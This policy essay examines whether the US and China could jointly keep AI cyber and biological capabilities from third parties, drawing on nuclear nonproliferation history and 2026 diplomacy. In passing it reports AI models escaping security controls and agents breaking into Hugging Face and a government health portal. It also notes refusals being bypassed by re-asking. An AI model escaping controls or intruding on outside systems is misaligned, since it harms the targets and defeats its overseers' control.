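The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures a model's cyber ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks it can complete. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April 2026 two closed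 models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

AISI's simulated attacks are easier than real ones because its practice networks contain planted weaknesses and have no defenders trying to stop the intruder. But in October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in real attacks on organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). We can't tell from this how many of the attacks would have failed without AI.

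The worry about biological weapons is that a model could guide an unskilled person through finding materials, making a pathogen and spreading it. Early in 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that the time to prepare had already begun.

In experiments, AI has helped people less than such warnings imply. In a RAND Corporation exercise published in 2024, teams that planned a biological attack with an AI model produced plans no more viable than those of teams with only the internet. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks similar to those needed to build a virus, in a real laboratory. Only about 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, and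 the difference could easily have been chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and models have improved since. But the trial suggests that much of the difficulty is in manual skill, which people may not learn quickly from a screen.

A hacker needs little beyond a model, a computer and a target, but a would-be bioterrorist also needs equipment and genetic material. Governments can try to limit access to these even if the models spread. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders and customers.

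### Five routes out of the laboratory

A capability can spread through open release, theft, distillation, independent training or rented access. Each route requires different measures, and the United States and China share an interest in only some of them.

Open release spreads dangerous capabilities most widely. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, monitor their use or ban a user, and people can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. So the only reliable measures come before release. A developer can keep the weights private, weaken the dangerous abilities first, or warn the owners of vulnerable systems. By November 2026 Chinese companies were doing all three, according to Ding and Anderson. Alibaba kept the weights of its newest Qwen model private, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their models, and Z.ai warned organisations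 about weaknesses before it released GLM-5.3 in August.

China's government has moved in the same direction. In October its commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. It matters whether the ban would cover published weights, because people abroad can download them immediately. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export rules can work only at the right chokepoints. Beijing may not go very far. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes a July speech in which Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, and then for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks China wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

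These were separate decisions, not a bargain with Washington, although American companies had been restricting their most cyber-capable models for months. They may still be important, since the nuclear cooperation also grew out of restraint that each superpower first adopted alone.

A third party could steal a model. One with a trillion weights fills about a terabyte if each weight takes one byte, so a thief could carry it on a pocket-sized drive. The owner would still have the original and may never notice the theft. Companies can limit who has access to the weights, encrypt them and restrict how much data can leave the building. The two governments would struggle to help each other protect weights, since each has reason to suspect the other of being the most capable thief. Russian security managers had similar doubts about American visitors in the 1990s.

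Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The copier needs only user accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Developers can look for accounts that ask systematic questions on a huge scale, and can hide the reasoning behind a model's answers. This conflict, too, is mostly between American and Chinese companies. But if the copier publishes its own model's weights, everyone else gets the copied abilities as well.

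Training a model independently requires skilled researchers, data and many chips, so it is feasible for governments and large companies but hardly for terrorists. Controls on chips are the obvious measure. They work best against someone trying to match the most advanced current models, and they become less effective as the cost of achieving a given capability falls.

For most people, the cheapest way to use a powerful model is to rent access to it. Chan estimates that several hundred dollars buys the use of models that outperform all but the best human programmers. The developer keeps control of a rented model. It can check who its customers are, block dangerous answers, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, or limit the model to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But an attacker banned by one company can try another, which is a reason for companies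 to adopt the common guidelines Chan proposes. Customers can also rent chips and run an open-weight model on them, so data centre owners would have to check their customers too.

A joint effort by Washington and Beijing would therefore help most with open release and rented access. Companies have strong commercial reasons to protect themselves against theft and distillation even without an agreement.

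### Chips compared with fissile material

Supporters of chip controls point out that production of advanced chips is highly concentrated. According to the AI Frontiers essay, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacturing of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The American company NVIDIA dominates their design. More countries could make fissile material in 1970 than can make these chips today.

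| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of states | Mainly one manufacturer, which relies on one maker of key machines |
| Detecting it | Plants are large, though some states have hidden them; a bomb's worth of material is small | Factories and the biggest data centres are hard to hide; a few dozen chips are not |
| Substitutes | None for a nuclear weapon | Older chips in larger numbers, more efficient training, rented chips |
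| Useful life | Decades or more | A few years before newer chips outclass them |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs its own material | One training run can produce unlimited copies |

The last difference, that models can be copied, weakens the analogy most. A country with enough plutonium for one bomb needs more plutonium to make a second, but a company that has trained one model can give it to the whole world at almost no cost, and the recipients do not need the chips that trained it. In this respect chips are more like enrichment plants than like uranium. Controls on chips can limit who trains a model but have little effect on who gets it afterwards.

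Chips become outdated quickly, which helps countries trying to restrict them. Uranium stolen in 1992 would still work in a bomb, but a smuggler who wants to stay near the AI frontier has to keep smuggling newer chips. However, the AI Frontiers essay cites reports of large-scale smuggling of NVIDIA chips to China and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually replace foreign suppliers.

Politics makes joint chip controls harder still. Both superpowers supplied nuclear technology, whereas today the United States and its partners control the most advanced chips, and one purpose of the American rules is to hold China back. China is unlikely to help enforce a system that mainly targets it. It is easier to imagine a narrower arrangement in which each country tracks very large sales to third countries, but neither government could expect this to stop someone from running a downloaded model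 on a few chips.

### How far behind the open models are

Published weights matter less if they are far behind what closed models can do. As of 29 May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by four months on average, or 8 points on Epoch's index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months and 7 points, and Epoch's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

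In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so it was narrowing for cyberattack, while Epoch found that the overall gap was widening slightly.

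At the doubling time AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can manage tasks about two to three times as long as the best open ones can. This calculation is rough because the lag and the doubling time come from different tests.

The true gap could be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost half. Epoch's four-month gap would then be seven or eight months. AISI could not say whether open models would match the jumps of April 2026 as quickly as earlier ones.

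The danger may also arrive sooner than the figures suggest. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and expects it slightly underestimated them. The newsletter Interconnects reads Epoch's data as showing a gap of three to seven months since early 2025, but objects that standard tests leave out the software tools programmers normally use with these models. Attackers also care about price and freedom from restrictions. In AISI's tests, a long attack run cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again.

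### What a few months can buy

Toner calls the period before a capability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. Companies and governments know from closed models what attackers will soon be able to do, and can use those models to prepare. Software companies can find and repair flaws. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for outbreaks, stockpile protective equipment, and help power companies and hospitals improve their defences. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* likewise proposes resilience as the general approach to catastrophic risks, and warns that drastic restrictions could make things worse.

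Four to seven months is enough for some of this work. A software company can repair a flaw within weeks of learning about it, though its customers may take much longer to install the repair. A hospital network that needed three years to replace its vulnerable computers would have finished 11 to 19 per cent of the work by the time open models caught up. If the United States and China could delay open release of the relevant capability by another year, the network would have 16 to 19 months and could finish about half. Biological defences take longer than software repairs. The first Covid-19 vaccines, developed faster than any before them, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation.

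So a delay is worth having only if people use it, because it doesn't keep the capability from anyone for long. The hospital's attackers would still get their model in the second year. Defenders may also have to deal with several new capabilities at once, each with its own deadline. Toner admits that adaptation could fail if AI progresses very quickly, or if someone finds a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking.

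Keeping a capability from others in the long run would require that nobody develop it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, proposes something close to this. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances everywhere while letting people keep using current, safe systems. Such an agreement would bind the two rivals too, so it resembles Baruch's plan of 1946 more than the NPT. As under Baruch's plan, each side would have to trust controls on its own most valuable projects.

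### Other governments and small groups

The United States and the Soviet Union worried mostly about other states getting nuclear weapons, and terrorists became a main concern only later. Rival AI powers would probably worry about terrorists first and states later, because the easiest ways to get dangerous capabilities are open to everyone and the two powers have little reason to agree on which governments to exclude.

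Unlike a criminal group, a government can build data centres, hire researchers, steal weights with its intelligence services and wait several years for results. Chip controls could keep some governments from training frontier models, and Toner thinks they are much more realistic for this purpose than for stopping someone with a few chips in a basement. But Washington and Beijing both gain money and influence by selling AI to friendly countries. In the collusion model, rivals stop cooperating when each gains enough from letting its own clients have the technology. They have stronger reasons to share AI than they had to share the bomb, since a customer gets useful medicine, software and factories as well as the means of attack. The two might agree to deny certain help to a country that neither needs, though it is hard to say which country that would be.

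However, states can punish a government for an attack by targeting its territory, trade or officials, provided that investigators can work out who carried out the attack. This was also true of nuclear states, and it is one reason governments need not keep every capability from every state.

Small groups have less to lose, and they don't need to train a model themselves. A model whose developer has not published the weights is the AI equivalent of a well-guarded uranium store. Guarding the weights works only until someone else releases an open model with the same capability.

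American and Chinese companies make most of the leading AI models, both open and closed, so the two governments could influence most of the supply without first persuading dozens of others. The nuclear powers lacked this advantage by the 1980s, and the United States and China may not keep it. If a third country began to publish models as good as China's, restraint by the United States and China would do little except send customers to that country. They would then need its agreement, as the London suppliers needed France's.

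### What would the others get?

The NPT's non-nuclear members obtained a promise of peaceful nuclear technology, and countries without leading AI companies would have at least as good a reason to ask for something in return. Qi writes that many developing countries are more exposed to AI-enabled crime and less able to respond to it, and wants US–Chinese cooperation to provide "capacity-building, not technological exclusion".

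The two powers could offer cheap access to closed models, help with cyber and biological defences, and open weights for every model below some level of danger. But AI has no equivalent of uranium's enrichment level, which nuclear inspectors can measure. A model that is very good at repairing software is also good at finding flaws to attack. Developers can try to remove the dangerous capabilities, as Tencent says it did, but nobody has a simple measurement that separates them from the useful ones.

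A promise of rented access is also weak because the owner can withdraw it. A ministry that built its services on an American or Chinese model would depend on that country's goodwill, much as buyers of Soviet reactors depended on Soviet fuel. Other countries might also ask the two powers to control their own systems better. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that some of their models had escaped security controls and attacked outside websites, so the danger did not come only from third parties.

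This is part of a strong case for open models. AISI, which takes their risks seriously, says that users can run them privately, adapt them, and rely on them to stay the same if a supplier changes its plans. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models are not inherently more dangerous than closed ones, and that government restrictions favouring one kind of company are the greater risk. Leaders of closed-model companies do have a commercial interest in calling their cheaper competitors unsafe.

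The best reply is that a developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them, whereas it can restrict a closed model the same day it finds the model more dangerous than it thought. Hall argues in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the popularity of Chinese open-weight models shows the limits of safeguards that a developer has to operate itself. These points support caution about the few most capable models, but not restrictions on the hundreds of others, which add little to what an attacker can already download.

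DeepSeek has adopted a rule of roughly this kind. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a report by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the company says it may withhold the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier in a risky field, such as cybercrime or chemical or biological risks, unless its own analysis documents a margin of safety. DeepSeek admits that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, and it would judge its own models. The same report cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31. Without such results, neither Washington nor a government asked to forgo these models could tell whether DeepSeek was applying its rule.

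## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, 2023–2026

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI on and off since 2023. They have agreed to keep talking, to set up an alert channel for serious incidents, and to keep humans in charge of some military decisions. Most of these talks and agreements concern the danger each country's AI poses to the other. Third parties come up mainly in reports of what officials planned to discuss, and neither government has made a detailed commitment to keep any AI capability from them.

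### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England on the risks of the most capable AI models. The signatories warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and were particularly worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In principle, their warning covers harm by terrorists and criminals, but they made no specific commitments to address it.

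Two weeks later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and both sides called the meeting "constructive", as Xu and Yang (2024) report in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans treated the talks as a matter of national security and technology governance, while China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had done. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and there was no second meeting.

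The two governments cooperated better at the United Nations that year, where each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. China's resolution was about helping developing countries build their AI capabilities, so it did concern third parties, but as recipients of the technology.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was more specific than anything in the Bletchley declaration, but it covered only their own arsenals. Biden left office two months later. In February 2025 China signed the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris, and the United States refused to. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years after the Geneva meeting without official talks.

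### Beijing and New York, May to September 2026

President Trump restarted the process when he visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, mentioned better governance and the common welfare of the international community, but not misuse.

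American media reported a more specific agenda for the summit, which neither government officially confirmed. The Wire China lists the three reported topics as unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. According to other press reports that month, both governments planned to stop such actors from exploiting the most powerful models. That reported plan is the closest the two have come to the nuclear precedent, and the texts they published later do not go as far.

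By July the expected agenda for Xi's return visit to Washington also included intellectual property, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Americans asked for talks because they feared China was gaining the upper hand. This fits the deterrence model, in which a rival sees an offer to cooperate as weakness. But it was only commentary, and Xi accepted the talks anyway.

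Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, led the US side. He said on 16 September that Washington was open to discussing how to avoid shared risks, and that he expected the talks to cover both open- and closed-weight models (quoted in Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). The talks would then include open-weight models, which are the easiest for criminals to get.

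Four days later, after meeting the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two countries to have a shared view of "common threats", according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). He did not say what the threats were or mention non-state actors in the remarks that Sedensky quotes. Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

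### The agreement of 25 September

After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. According to the White House list, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries have established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and will hold the next exchange "by November 2026". They have also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

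The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost identical, except that it puts the next exchange "in November" and calls the technology AI instead of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the name, while the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

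Neither version of the AI clause mentions third parties, although the presidents discussed them on other subjects. The Chinese list records an agreement that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. It also reports that police in the two countries had recently caught dozens of suspects in several joint cases involving new synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them. Joint action against people who misuse AI would probably resemble this police work, with each side passing on leads about particular suspects and suppliers.

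In the talks themselves, Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and should work together to prevent misuse and abuse, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. The first request was plainly about American chip controls, and the United States has shown interest only in the second.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

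According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to use their next summit, in Shenzhen, to exchange their best methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also said that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

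Sharing test methods could give third-party attackers less reason to switch from one country's models to the other's. But a developer can learn from an excellent test that its model is dangerous and still publish the model. Companies may also hesitate to share their best tests of cyberattack ability, because rivals can learn from them which skills to train.

Three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other talks were supposed to deal with misuse directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They also said that the alert mechanism was not yet working and that the two sides still relied largely on contact between senior officials.

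Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The American account comes mostly from interviews and a press conference over the following days, and the Chinese one from Xinhua's report of what Xi said, which Global Times (2026) reproduced.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military decisions | Humans must always take part when AI is involved | No separate mention |
| Safety in general | "Joint guardrails" and moderate regulation | More communication and coordination; AI must always stay under human control |
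| Misuse by others | Attackers use Chinese models, so American companies must stay ahead | No mention of AI misuse, but praise for joint work against online fraud and drugs |

Bessent described the military part of the agreement in a television interview on 20 November, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two governments left this out of their written statements, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, so outsiders cannot tell what counts as a major action. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA that clear limits are needed because commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He added that China's armed forces want AI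 because it speeds up decisions. The United States has similar ambitions, and the Pentagon had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before the summit.

Trump announced the guardrails at the White House the same day. This was a change of position, since he had resisted new rules in September. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. He was under pressure at home, where a series of technology outages had led him to replace his cyber director. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump had told Fox News he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

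None of this refers to third parties, although on 19 November the two presidents joined Putin in promising a dialogue on preventing nuclear proliferation. Both September texts included a promise of an exchange on AI in November. The presidents' conversation may have been that exchange, since neither government appears to have announced a separate one. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

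### Which incidents count?

The incident channel is the most practical of these agreements and the least defined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The Shenzhen summit did not publicly settle either question.

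Specialists whom VOA consulted disagree about which incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings would look for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include both accidents in AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, she would want both leaders told quickly.

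The definition largely determines whether the channel covers third parties. Suppose a criminal group in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to shut down an American hospital. If the rule covered only accidents, China would have no reason to call, because nothing went wrong in a Chinese laboratory. If it also covered deliberate attacks, the United States could use the channel to ask for help tracing the group, and China could say that it was not responsible. This use resembles the common understanding of 1985, in which the superpowers agreed to consult if terrorists set off a nuclear device.

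The incidents of 2026 would be hard to handle through a two-country channel. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health portal. China was not the victim in either case, so whether the United States should have told China depends on the channel's purpose. There was little to report if the channel is meant to prevent misunderstandings, but Chinese developers could have used the information if the aim is to learn from accidents.

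Triolo also writes that before either government could give a warning, it would need a domestic rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, an agreed threshold for passing them on, and technical staff to run the service, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. He thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, depending on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. For example, an American company that reported how its agents escaped would also reveal weaknesses in its security.

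Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. The maritime talks are currently regular. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), officers met in Hawaii in May and, in the week of the Shenzhen summit, in Shanghai, where they reviewed the rules for encounters and chose topics for 2027.

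But China cancelled the same talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024. It cut off contact during a crisis, when the two navies most needed to talk. The US–Soviet consultations on proliferation, by contrast, continued after the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983.

### Chips, copying and competing partners

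Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been able to rent time on them in other countries' data centres. Bessent said afterwards that remote access "has been curtailed". The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and he said Chinese buyers had ordered few.

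The rule affects third countries, but mainly to stop them from serving the rival. A data centre owner in Malaysia, for example, can presumably keep its chips as long as it monitors who rents them. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear export conditions meant to keep bomb material from the buyer itself.

China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. He Weiwen, a Chinese trade expert, told Global Times that the United States should take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced. Trump's officials have disagreed about how strict to be. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has been more wary. Trump has said that he wants China to get only older chips and would accept it getting none, but he also acknowledges the objection that China will then make its own.

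The day before it issued the chip rule, the United States announced a declaration with nine partners: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed and exclusive groups.

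The 2026 group is, on paper, a suppliers' group like the one that met in London in 1975. But the London group included the Soviet Union from the start, whereas the United States organised the 2026 group without China and partly against it. In July, China formed its own AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai. Both powers are therefore competing to supply other countries with AI, which gives each a reason to offer easy terms.

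Accusations of copying add to the distrust. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through fraudulent accounts. Intellectual property was supposed to be a main topic of the September summit, but it does not appear in China's list of the summit's results.

### Rivals who still want to win

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the NPT in 1968, neither was trying to keep the other from having nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949. The arms race continued, and the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, but each side had given up hope of being the only nuclear power. Either one could therefore help restrain West Germany or South Africa without helping its rival get the bomb.

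American policy on AI is more like its nuclear policy in 1946, when the United States had a lead it hoped to keep. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said the day after the Shenzhen summit, and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both sides think they can still win, each has to consider whether a joint measure would affect who wins.

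In the collusion model, this can be enough to stop rivals from cooperating. In the invented example where two rivals share the burden of stopping a third party, each gives up 8 units to avoid losing 10, so both take part. Now suppose that taking part also reveals something about each side's models or security, and that each values the secret it gives away at 3. Each would then have to give up 11 to avoid losing 10, so neither acts, even though both fear the third party as much as before.

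The contrast with 1968 is weaker for abilities that both countries already have. If an American and a Chinese model can each find serious flaws in hospital software, the two governments could agree to keep that ability from others without affecting who leads. But they might act too late, because Chinese companies have often published the weights of their best models soon after finishing them. By the time China has an ability, much of the world may have it too. Alibaba's decision to keep its newest model private suggests this can change.

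### Open models and slowing down

Open-weight models come from companies in both countries, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China and Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia in the United States. Both governments have encouraged such models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that open models let start-ups and researchers work without depending on one supplier, and let organisations with sensitive data run a model themselves. The administration also hoped that American open models would become the world's standard, and left the decision to publish to developers.

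Chinese leaders present open source mostly as a way to share AI with other countries, though Xi has added that AI must remain secure and controllable. The foreign ministry speaks of "open and inclusive development". Chinese companies probably also hope that free models will win foreign users who might otherwise pay an American company.

Bessent said in September that the talks would cover open models. In November he said that any AI attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He had some evidence, since CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers were using DeepSeek's model in real attacks. But his general claim is wrong, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American models. He also presented hacking as a problem with China, although China might help to stop the hackers.

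The two governments agree that they don't want to slow AI development. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). He has told Fox News that he would not accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". The Chinese foreign ministry responded to American companies' calls for a slower pace by warning against "fear-mongering". The nuclear powers likewise found it easier to resist disarmament commitments together than to restrain Iran or North Korea.

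### How much to expect

Some analysts think the talks matter more than their results so far suggest. The September summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the alert mechanism set a precedent other countries might follow. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) call the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

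McGuire expects much less. He thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship will allow, though he accepts that talking could help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would accept, in the short term, a conversation about how each country sees those risks and what it can do about them at home. Events since September have mostly supported the pessimists' view. Two months after the governments agreed to set up the channel, they had not said who would run it, and they had added new restrictions and spoken promises.

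Several of the optimists also ask for fairly modest things. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China worries that the ability to carry out cyber and biological attacks is spreading to non-state actors, and that one side could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. She calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends exchanges on testing, joint or parallel exercises, and agreed terminology. Exercises could be the most useful of these against third-party threats, because officials who had practiced responding to a terrorist attack together would at least have decided whom to call.

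MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines and restrictions on releasing models until the two sides have built some trust. This is a sensible way to keep the talks alive, since both governments value their open models. But these measures would do the most to keep dangerous capabilities from third parties. If building trust takes three years, companies will have published several more generations of models before the negotiators discuss these measures.
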